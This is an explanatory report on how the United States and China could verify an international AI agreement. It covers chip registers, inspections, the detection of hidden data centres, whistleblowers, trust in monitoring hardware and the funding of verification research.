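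Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them. International inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. One is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility, which the agency compares with what its inspectors find. Krawec suggests a confidential equivalent for AI that would list a data centre's chips and other hardware.

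For chips, the comparison would be simple bookkeeping:

expected chips = last count + deliveries − transfers − scrapped chips

Suppose the data centre with 100,000 chips receives 5,000 more, sends 2,000 elsewhere and scraps 500. It should then have 102,500. If inspectors find 101,900, the owner has to explain what happened to the other 600. Inspectors would also have to check serial numbers, because an owner could replace a missing chip with a broken one.

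Before there is a treaty, a government can design chip registers, train inspectors and make its own companies keep suitable records, but it needs a rival's consent to count the chips in that rival's data centres. Krawec considers the idea hard to carry out for now because no international body has the power to demand such registers.

Military sites are the hardest to verify. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to let anyone track them. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Satellite images, studies of the power supply and purchase records might partly replace an inspection, but they can't show what is inside a building.

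### A register from factory to data centre

Inspectors can count the chips at a site, but they also need to know how many chips exist elsewhere. A register would follow each new chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is feasible because so few companies are involved. These include the manufacturer TSMC, the three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If the register covered every new chip, verifiers would have to search only for chips sold before it began.

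Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and that 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

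A register that covered 99% of the 20.2 million chips would miss about 200,000. OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of 2026, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, according to William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The missing chips could support a training run of that size if one owner controlled enough of them.

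Fithian is optimistic about finding most chips because they are expensive and leave long paper trails. Companies record them when they make them, sell them and write them off against tax. This argument is good for private companies but weaker for governments. A state that wants to hide chips from a rival doesn't need the tax deduction, and it can order its companies to falsify their books.

Governments can begin a chip register at home and share it with allies. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also wants them to identify stockpiles abroad, act against smuggling, and encourage small customers to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips. He considers the spread of hardware difficult to reverse. That is a good reason to start early, because a chip's history is hard to reconstruct after several unrecorded sales. But a register that both the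 United States and China trusted would need records from Chinese factories and a way for China to check the American records.

### Why hidden sites are hard to find

Data centres have to get rid of a lot of heat, so their cooling equipment often reveals them. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, but the building could cover as little as 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cooling tower on a small building would therefore give an analyst looking at satellite images reason to be suspicious.

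Smaller sites look much more ordinary, but they could still break a strict limit on training. MIRI's draft treaty, described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how quickly a hidden site could reach that limit, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

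| H100 chips | Power | Typical cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month and look like a small hotel from above. A site with 100 could fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The draft treaty would therefore ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. That threshold makes sense because, by the same estimate, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit. However, nobody could enforce the ban by looking for buildings.

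Scher and Thiergart warn that new training methods could also let several hidden sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, contribute to one large run. At about 1 kW per chip, each site would need roughly 5 MW, which a state could conceal fairly easily. This is one reason they would track chips as well as buildings.

The estimate that satellites can reliably find sites as small as 10 MW rests on a single analysis. Its image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the analysis didn't include sites that anyone was trying to hide. If a state did try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out.

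Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres use a lot of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 MW. An agency searching for a small hidden site would have far more data centres to check than one searching for a large site, in addition to other kinds of building.

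Governments can use satellites without anyone's permission. But they need access to a rival's airspace to fly aircraft openly, and help from its electricity companies to get reliable power records. Before a treaty, intelligence agencies could map the known sites and practise monitoring them.

Researchers could help without waiting for governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a database that automatically collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities. The database updates twice a day, and analysts check the entries for their assigned countries. Krawec proposes a public version for AI that would also include patents and shipping information on hardware. She rates this highly feasible because it requires neither secret information nor the consent of states or companies. The coverage would be incomplete, and a careful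 cheat would avoid publicity, but the database could reveal purchases that don't match a country's declarations.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Because progress on detection may be harder, they don't conclude that most research should move there.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

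Staff know things that nobody can see from outside a building. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, because both have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. An engineer might know about an unregistered delivery of chips, and a researcher might know that a supposedly harmless project has another purpose.

The draft treaty relies on people partly because it would ban some AI research, which may need too few chips for a register to help. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so inspectors could interview them regularly. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

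The method has clear weaknesses. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and small hidden sites employ few people who could report them. Interviews would also become much less useful if AI systems did most of the research.

Before there is a treaty, governments can protect whistleblowers at home and set up secure ways to report violations. Barnett recommends both, and suggests interview programmes and permanent on-site inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But American law can't protect a Chinese engineer from the Chinese government. A treaty would need to let inspectors speak to staff in private, and it might have to offer whistleblowers and their families a safe way to leave the country. Even then, if nobody reported a violation, inspectors would not know whether staff had nothing to report or were afraid to speak.

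### What an inspection body needs

Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Both countries would also verify compliance themselves, so neither would have to rely entirely on the shared institution.

This arrangement realistically reflects who holds power, but the council would have to consider accusations against its own members. The inspectors' mandate should therefore let them send their findings to both governments without either's approval. It should also specify which sites they can visit, with how much notice, and what they can examine there.

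Staffing could be a problem, because many of the people who understand frontier AI work for the companies they would be inspecting. The inspection body would need rules on conflicts of interest and on when a former inspector can join a competitor. It would also have to decide which notes, photographs and measurements inspectors can take away. A sensible initial reporting procedure would be to give the inspected party a short time to explain a discrepancy, then pass the evidence and the explanation to both governments.

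The nuclear agency reaches its conclusions by comparing what states declare, what inspectors find, and what it learns from other sources. An AI body could likewise compare a company's chip list with its own inspectors' count and with shipping records. States can also volunteer more information to the nuclear agency than the rules require, and provide it more often. Krawec thinks AI companies could do the same by publishing incident reports and safety test results, although this would depend on their willingness.

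But the nuclear agency draws its overall conclusions about each country only about once a year. An AI body would have to work faster, because in the earlier worked example, a deal with a strong temptation to cheat failed when detection took four quarters.

Mock inspections could show whether inspectors can reliably check a company's chips against its records. Britain and Norway used a mock warhead to practise inspecting nuclear disarmament, and a government could run a similar exercise in a willing company's data centre. One team would hide some chips or alter the records, and another would try to find out what had changed. The exercise would measure how long a count takes, whether inspectors can read serial numbers without stopping the machines, and how often honest records contain mistakes. It could also test what inspectors accidentally learn about the company's models, which would give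 companies better evidence about the risk to their secrets than a promise of confidentiality. Exercises between American and Chinese teams would teach more, but both governments would have to agree to them.

### Deals made before the tools are ready

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They think states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon. This would take a lot of political will, because the extra access is burdensome.

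*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", a deal that relies almost entirely on access. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Under their proposal, the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but not change them. Companies already collect much of this information. Inspectors would start with the largest computing jobs, and could use AI systems to search the rest for violations.

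Choussat and Khoja think this would be enough to enforce detailed rules. Inspectors could, for example, limit how long AI agents do research unsupervised, or allow further training for medicine but not for other skills. If they are right, even a narrow deal could begin without better verification technology, which weakens the argument that states must build the tools first.

The main drawback is that inspectors would see almost everything that gives one company an advantage over another. Choussat and Khoja reply that employees already carry secrets between companies, and that China and the United States could steal many of the others. This is only partly convincing, because inspectors would have permission to read nearly all of the secrets, while a spy may get only some and risks getting caught. Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each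 other's bases for more than two decades. But counting warheads did not require either country to reveal its warhead designs.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, whole-lab inspection makes cheating much easier to detect but also exposes the most secrets, so it is plausible mainly when both governments fear the race more than they fear the inspectors. The leading country has more secrets to lose and would probably need more persuading. Inspectors would also have to know about every important laboratory. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the declared chips, which again raises the problem of the missing million.

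States that wanted to keep their secrets could switch chips off instead, which Barnett describes as a last resort if nobody trusts the monitoring. Rival inspectors would only have to confirm that the machines had no power, but the owners would lose all the income from them. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips have a useful life of four years, each idle year wastes about $780 million, not counting the building or the services that customers lose.

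AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a milder stopgap for the United States alone. The government would temporarily ban companies from improving their frontier models, and could enforce the ban by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would preserve much of their income. In an agreement between rivals, however, the verifier would still have to make sure that the chips were not secretly training a model.

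### The hardwired pause

Another proposal would shift much of the checking from data centres to chip factories. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", Nautilus reported. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As production increased, states would phase out the older chips.

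In the newspaper article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, argue that a few controls on factories and their suppliers would help a great deal. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on a single German company for the mirrors. A cheat would also have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well beyond GPT-6 Astra, while pretending that the chips were doing something else.

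Hidden sites are less of a threat to the hardwired pause than to MIRI's draft, because the pause mainly has to prevent models much better than today's best, whereas MIRI's draft would ban training on a far smaller scale. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in a month but would make little progress towards a successor to Astra. This advantage would shrink as training methods became more efficient.

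The plan would also preserve the income from existing models, and once the older chips were gone, inspectors would have less reason to examine what companies compute. Until then, states would have to find and monitor the millions of training-capable chips already in use. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are still being developed and will probably take some time to become reliable. Factories could stop adding to the stock fairly quickly, but the rest of the pause would at first pose much the same verification problem as any other deal.

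In the English version of their article, published by Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that a pause might not last without a complete enough census of existing chips. They also warn that companies with approved models could become monopolists. They propose internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work. Inspectors would have to monitor these preserves too.

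The proposal assumes that the United States and China each want to pause if they can verify that the other is pausing. It also depends on the supply chain staying concentrated, which Barnett wants to ensure through export controls on chipmaking equipment. Fithian notes that such controls have pushed China to try to build a complete supply chain of its own, though he thinks it is still far from succeeding. If it succeeded, a pause would depend much more on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

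## Whether a rival would trust the tools

The United States could build a monitoring device that passed every test by American engineers, and China might still refuse to install it. A treaty needs both sides to believe the same measurements, and they have different reasons for doubt. The prover worries that the device will spy on it or let a foreign government switch off its machines. The verifier worries that the supplier built the device to give false readings, or that the prover has since tampered with it.

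Choosing a different supplier changes who worries about what:

| Supplier of the device | Prover's main fear | Verifier's main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's country | Spying or remote shutdown | Tampering after installation |
| Prover's country | Few worries | False reports built in from the start |
| Third country | Supplier secretly helps the verifier | Supplier secretly helps the prover |

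The tools are harder to trust when the AI chip itself supplies the evidence, because Chinese inspectors would then depend on Nvidia, and American inspectors on Chinese chipmakers. Ordinary testing can't rule out a back door (a hidden way to access or control a device), because a well-made one does nothing until it receives a secret signal.

### The H20 dispute

China made its suspicions public on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in the H20, a less advanced AI chip that Nvidia was selling in China. According to the official Chinese report, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), some American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. The regulator also said American AI experts had disclosed that the technology to track Nvidia's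 chips and shut them down remotely was mature.

In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator also claims that Nvidia's chips have serious security problems, but it doesn't identify any. The existence of a mature tracking technology also doesn't show that the H20 contains it.

Geopolitechs thinks the main trigger was American interest in checking where chips are. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, and a week before the summons the White House had published an AI plan that proposed exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". China's Ministry of State Security had also warned on 21 July that foreign chips might contain back doors that could turn on microphones or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips instead.

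Nvidia denied the allegation at once. A spokesperson said its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company added that its chips should not have such back doors either, and pointed out that they run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. The post was a reply to proposals for controls that could disable chips without the user's knowledge and consent. A treaty device would be different because both governments would know about it and agree to it. But anyone who stole the keys to an openly installed shutdown function could still use it.

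The denial does not seem to have reassured Beijing. By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

It is hard to tell how much of this was fear of spying. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, and warning about foreign back doors helps with that. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips because China was trying to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Whatever the motive in 2025, Chinese officials now have an argument against American monitoring hardware. Nvidia's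 location software, introduced in December 2025, supports the regulator's claim that tracking was feasible, though it is not a secret back door.

### Whether export controls spoil the tools

The H20 dispute suggests that using a tool for export control first could make it harder to use in a treaty. No American law required chip tracking in July 2025, but proposals for it were enough for Chinese regulators to summon Nvidia. Export controls also aim to keep chips from China, whereas a treaty would bind both countries. A Chinese official who first encountered location checks as a way to enforce export controls would have good reason to distrust them in a treaty.

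American policy has sustained the association. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the American and Chinese leaders met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In December, Congress was considering ways to stop Chinese customers from using restricted chips through cloud services, according to UA.News's *China to engage both US parties in Congress*.

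The contrary view is that export controls create the demand that pays for the tools. Treaty verification has no customers until there is a treaty, but concern about smuggling has already helped bring Nvidia's location software into commercial use. Without that concern, location checks might have remained a research project.

This is a good argument for developing the methods, but a weaker one for reusing the products. Engineers could build the same signal-timing method into a new device, with keys that neither government controls alone. China is unlikely to accept the existing version, in which Nvidia certifies the chips and runs the servers. Ordinary customers could also fund some of the work, for example if they want proof that a company is running the AI model they paid for. Work funded this way would be less politically sensitive. China's distrust may also be limited to certain tools.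 Network taps and recomputation have played little part in export controls, so China has less reason to associate them with smuggling.

### Earning trust from both sides

If engineers published a device's circuits and software, both governments could search them for hidden functions, and each could build its own copy. This is much more practical for a simple tap than for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors. But a published design doesn't prove that a particular device matches it.

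To check that, the suspicious side could choose some devices at random and take them apart. Suppose that the verifier delivers 20 taps, of which three are rigged, and the prover opens ten and installs the rest. If the prover's engineers always recognise a rigged tap, the chance that they miss all three is

10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 10.5%

The engineers would therefore find at least one rigged tap about 89% of the time. If only one tap is rigged, their chance falls to 50%. If every tap has the same flaw, opening one is enough, but only if the engineers know what to look for. The verifier would have to seal or guard the ten unopened taps to stop the prover from altering them before installation. Buying ordinary commercial equipment anonymously would also help, because the manufacturer wouldn't know which units to rig.

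Each side could also use its own equipment in parallel, as American and Soviet scientists did when they measured the same nuclear explosions in 1988. If an American tap and a Chinese tap record traffic on the same cable, a false fingerprint from one won't match the other's. The mismatch doesn't show which tap is wrong, so both sides would need a procedure for investigating it together.

Parallel taps protect against false reports but not against leaks, since either tap could send secrets to the side that built it. To stop leaks, engineers could put one device from each side in series, so that data gets out only if both let it through. But either side could then block the traffic, which revives the fear of remote shutdown. For cables the verifier only needs to watch, a passive splitter is safer because it can't interrupt the traffic.

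Joint red-team exercises, in which experts from both countries try to break the same device, would expose it to a wider range of attacks. But an intelligence agency that finds a serious flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it later, so passing the exercise would show only that the device withstood the attacks each side was willing to reveal. Governments could instead attack copies in private and reject any design they found unsafe, without saying why. That would protect their methods, but the engineers would have to guess what to fix, and a government that wanted to delay the treaty could keep rejecting designs.

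Shared testbeds are easier to arrange because they involve no real secrets. Engineers from both countries could run public AI models on a few servers, stage violations and see whether the equipment detects them. A neutral country could host the testbed, so neither team would have to work on the other's territory.

A neutral site is less attractive for a working trusted cluster, which would process the secret weights of commercial or military models. The host country's spies might want those weights too. The nuclear test ban's data centre is in Vienna, but seismic recordings are much less sensitive than model weights. Cankaya and colleagues suggest surrounding untrusted computers with taps, which could allow the cluster to stay on the prover's own site, though the verifier would then have to protect its equipment there.

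### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

Most of these methods require American and Chinese experts to work together, and the two governments had only recently begun a formal dialogue on AI. China confirmed plans for the dialogue after President Donald Trump visited Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

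Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced a promise of another session in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that Washington now calls AI "super intelligence". Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

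In mid-November the incident channel was still not working. The governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA (2026). No public reports of a change had appeared by early December.

Even with a working channel, governments would need information to share. A commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. It puts the annual budget of CAISI, the main American body for testing AI, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the best experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.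 These gaps would also hamper a treaty, because a government can't declare company activities it doesn't know about.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC they had agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" for AI would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

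No written statement from the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard because militaries closely guard the details of their weapons.

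A more modest part of the talks, exchanging ways to test advanced models before release, may be more useful for verification. Bessent said before the summit that he expected the countries to do this, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A treaty that required models to pass a safety test would need a test both sides accepted, and their experts could start working on one without showing each other any model or chip.

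Neither government sounds ready to go much further. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) wrote after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI remained promising. Asia Times (2026) reported that other Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. Some American sceptics suspect China of a similar motive.

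### Chinese researchers and unofficial talks

Experts can meet without committing their governments to anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. In October, experts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, discussed practical ways to conduct an AI dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). General discussions like this can build relationships, but they involve far less cooperation than engineers from both countries opening up a network tap together.

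There may be very few Chinese engineers to invite. Participants at the Berkeley workshop on verification discussed when and how to include Chinese researchers, and concluded that mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and essentially nobody working on verification for treaties. They were giving an outside impression rather than a count, so they could have missed researchers who work for the government or publish only in Chinese. Some Chinese work done for other purposes is useful for verification, such as DeepSeek's software for making AI models give identical results each time.

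The Group of Scientific Experts had members from both sides of the Cold War long before negotiations on a full test ban began. If American and European engineers develop AI verification alone, Chinese experts may not see the designs until negotiations start. They would need time to study the devices, attack them and perhaps build their own versions. They might also reject design choices that would have been easy to change in a prototype.

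## Who is building verification tools, and with what money

The shortage of verification engineers extends well beyond China. In August 2026 IFP estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and called even that figure optimistic. The same month, Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that there were only about 15 full-time engineers. He counted fewer than a dozen projects, of which at most two had more than five full-time staff.

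Tom Milton runs Amodo, so he probably knows most of these engineers. He is also asking the British government to fund the field, which gives him a reason to understate how many people work in it. IFP's higher figure may include part-time and policy researchers. IFP thanks Milton for commenting on its report, so the two counts are not independent. Nobody seems to have published a newer count by early December.

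Many more people are interested in verification than work on it full time. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting on verification in May, held alongside a computer-security conference. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, organised it. Policy research is growing too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how the two countries could cooperate on verification, and its twelve authors appear to include several Chinese scholars. This is encouraging, but policy research doesn't increase the number of engineers working on verification.

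The field is so small that the same people are authors of several papers. Kulp, for example, is an author of the RAND paper on the four checks, the workshop report on chip features and the power-cable experiment. Agreement between papers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a larger field.

### Money spent and money proposed

Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million (about $20 million) on technical verification research aimed at international coordination, and perhaps as little as £5 million. In the early 1960s, Project Vela's research on underground nuclear tests cost roughly 35 times the higher figure a year, in today's money. Milton's total excludes work that companies do for other reasons. Nvidia has probably spent far more on confidential computing and location software, some of which could be useful in a treaty.

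Philanthropists have paid for some of the field's work. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, invited applications until June 2025 under its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* and expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. It wanted prototypes usable within one to five years, preferably made by updating or adding to existing chips. It also offered to fund tamper-resistant enclosures, attacks on existing security features, workshops and an organisation to build FlexHEG.

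Longview thought a state willing to tamper openly would probably succeed, so it aimed the money at deterring states that would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Much of the funding call concerned location checks and chip licences for enforcing American export controls, so some of the resulting tools may be among those China is least willing to accept.

The Future of Life Institute also has researchers working on verification, but it is unclear how much it spends on this.

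Governments have spent little on verification specifically. A government funds the attacking team for Lucid Computing's testbed, but Amodo doesn't name the government or give the amount. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Mint puts the budget of AISI's American equivalent at $10 million a year, less than the $15 million Delo reported. These budgets cover all of the two bodies' work, so they are a poor guide to spending on verification.

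| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| All technical research on verifying international deals | Under £15 million | Spent by August 2026, on Milton's estimate |
| Longview's 2025 call | $2–10 million | Expected awards |
| British verification project | £10 million | Proposed by Milton |
| AISI | About £66 million a year | Existing budget for all its work |
| The American testing body | At least $84 million a year | Proposed by IFP for all its work |
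| X-Labs, a US science programme | $1.5 billion over ten years | Allocated to research in general; IFP suggests using it for verification |

The first two rows may overlap, because Milton's total could include some of Longview's grants.

### What AI companies have contributed

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter, and Milton says both have expressed interest in verification. Neither seems to have promised a specific sum for it, but Anthropic has published a substantial piece of research.

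In November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released FlashProve with EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which IFP had ruled out for now because they took too much computation.

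FlashProve greatly weakens that objection. The earlier system that Karvonen and colleagues cited took about 44 minutes to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights. On a single H100 chip, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second for a model that uses about 17 billion weights per token. That is nearly 300,000 times as fast, although the comparison is rough because the models and probably the machines differ.

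Proving a reply still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, so proving every reply would take far too much computing, but proving a sample is practical. If each of the 300 random checks in the earlier example covered a request of 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce all the proofs in about 47 minutes. The verifier could check them on ordinary processors in about an hour and a half, without a trusted cluster or access to the model's weights.

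FlashProve is still a prototype, and the team tested it on one openly available model. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the code match. It is meant for customers and evaluators who want to know which model answered them. A treaty verifier would also need to check other people's replies without reading them.

### Why progress is slow

A rack-scale hardware system can cost over $3 million, and IFP thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions, which could be more than the whole field has spent so far. Early experiments need far less, and some used a single chip. The expense matters more when engineers want to test a complete system on the machines that AI companies use.

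Building the devices requires skilled people in addition to hardware. Participants in the Berkeley workshop wanted to recruit specialists in programmable chips, data-centre networks, optical components and cryptography, as well as people who build hardware for high-frequency trading. Most of these specialists could earn a good living elsewhere. Finding people to attack the devices may be even harder. Milton thinks this requires the experience of a state's own cyber experts, few of whom are free to join a startup.

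Engineers also don't know exactly what they should try to prove. Amodo wants companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can support several claims and others only one. For instance, a device that shows chips are running inference may not help show that a training run used the agreed data. Without guidance, the few engineers in this field could spend years on a claim that no negotiator needs.

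Nobody is responsible for providing that guidance or making sure the tools are ready. Milton thinks the field suffers from a bystander effect, in which everyone waits for someone else to start. IFP considers most of the promising technologies too far from a saleable product for industry to develop them alone.

### The IFP proposals

IFP has proposed an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) that would decide which claims the tools should support and by when, give grants to engineering teams, and advise diplomats on what a deal could include. Fist, Khan and colleagues include this proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a package they say should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than feared.

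AIVEC could start without the government, but IFP thinks official involvement would probably be crucial. Rival AI companies might not cooperate closely without it, and engineers need to know what a government would want to verify. IFP acknowledges that American involvement could make other countries trust the tools less, but thinks starting quickly matters more. That is risky after the H20 dispute, because finishing a device early saves no time if China refuses to install it.

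The consortium would coordinate shared testbeds, using hardware donated by AI companies and cloud providers. It would also offer small prizes for well-defined problems, such as recognising what a chip is doing from its power use even when the owner tries to disguise it. In a related field, the industry-funded ZPrize competitions paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, and average speeds improved by 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. IFP suggests another prize for faster proofs of AI work, although FlashProve has already made some of the progress that prize would reward.

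In a larger contest, teams would try to cheat one another. Each team, perhaps from a company or a national AI institute, would receive a cluster using less than 1 megawatt and sign mock agreements with the others. One agreement might allow inference but forbid training. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

The contest is the most useful of the IFP proposals, because few existing experiments involve opponents with a strong reason to win. It could also be expensive. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, a cluster at the upper limit would hold roughly 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices. Four such clusters would cost more than $120 million, so the contest would depend on donated hardware or much smaller clusters. IFP doesn't expect the contest to match an attack by a major state's intelligence agency.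 IFP also says it probably wouldn't reveal whether someone could defeat a system by blackmailing an employee, so experts would have to look for such weaknesses separately.

The next step would be to combine the successful tools in IFP's pilot data centre, for which it gives no price. It cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a different project, a small data centre designed to protect model weights from theft. IFP would keep the two projects separate because some verification equipment gives spies and hackers extra ways in. Any treaty would have to deal with this conflict, since the data centres a rival most wants to check are likely to hold the most valuable weights.

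IFP also wants DARPA to fund complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund the underlying science. The NSF could do this without new money from Congress by using its X-Labs programme, which funds technical work that universities and companies struggle to do by themselves.

### The case for Britain taking the lead

Milton wants Britain to start sooner and more cheaply. He proposes a verification team inside AISI that would do its own research, fund other groups and run joint experiments with companies and foreign governments. He thinks a £10 million project, about 15% of AISI's annual budget, would immediately put Britain in the lead.

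Milton's argument is partly commercial. Britain doesn't train leading models or make leading chips, but verification devices might eventually go into every AI data centre in the world. Britain also has relevant expertise in AISI and its National Cyber Security Centre. Milton points out that around 1988 to 1990 Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites, to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. He suggests doing the same at British data centres.

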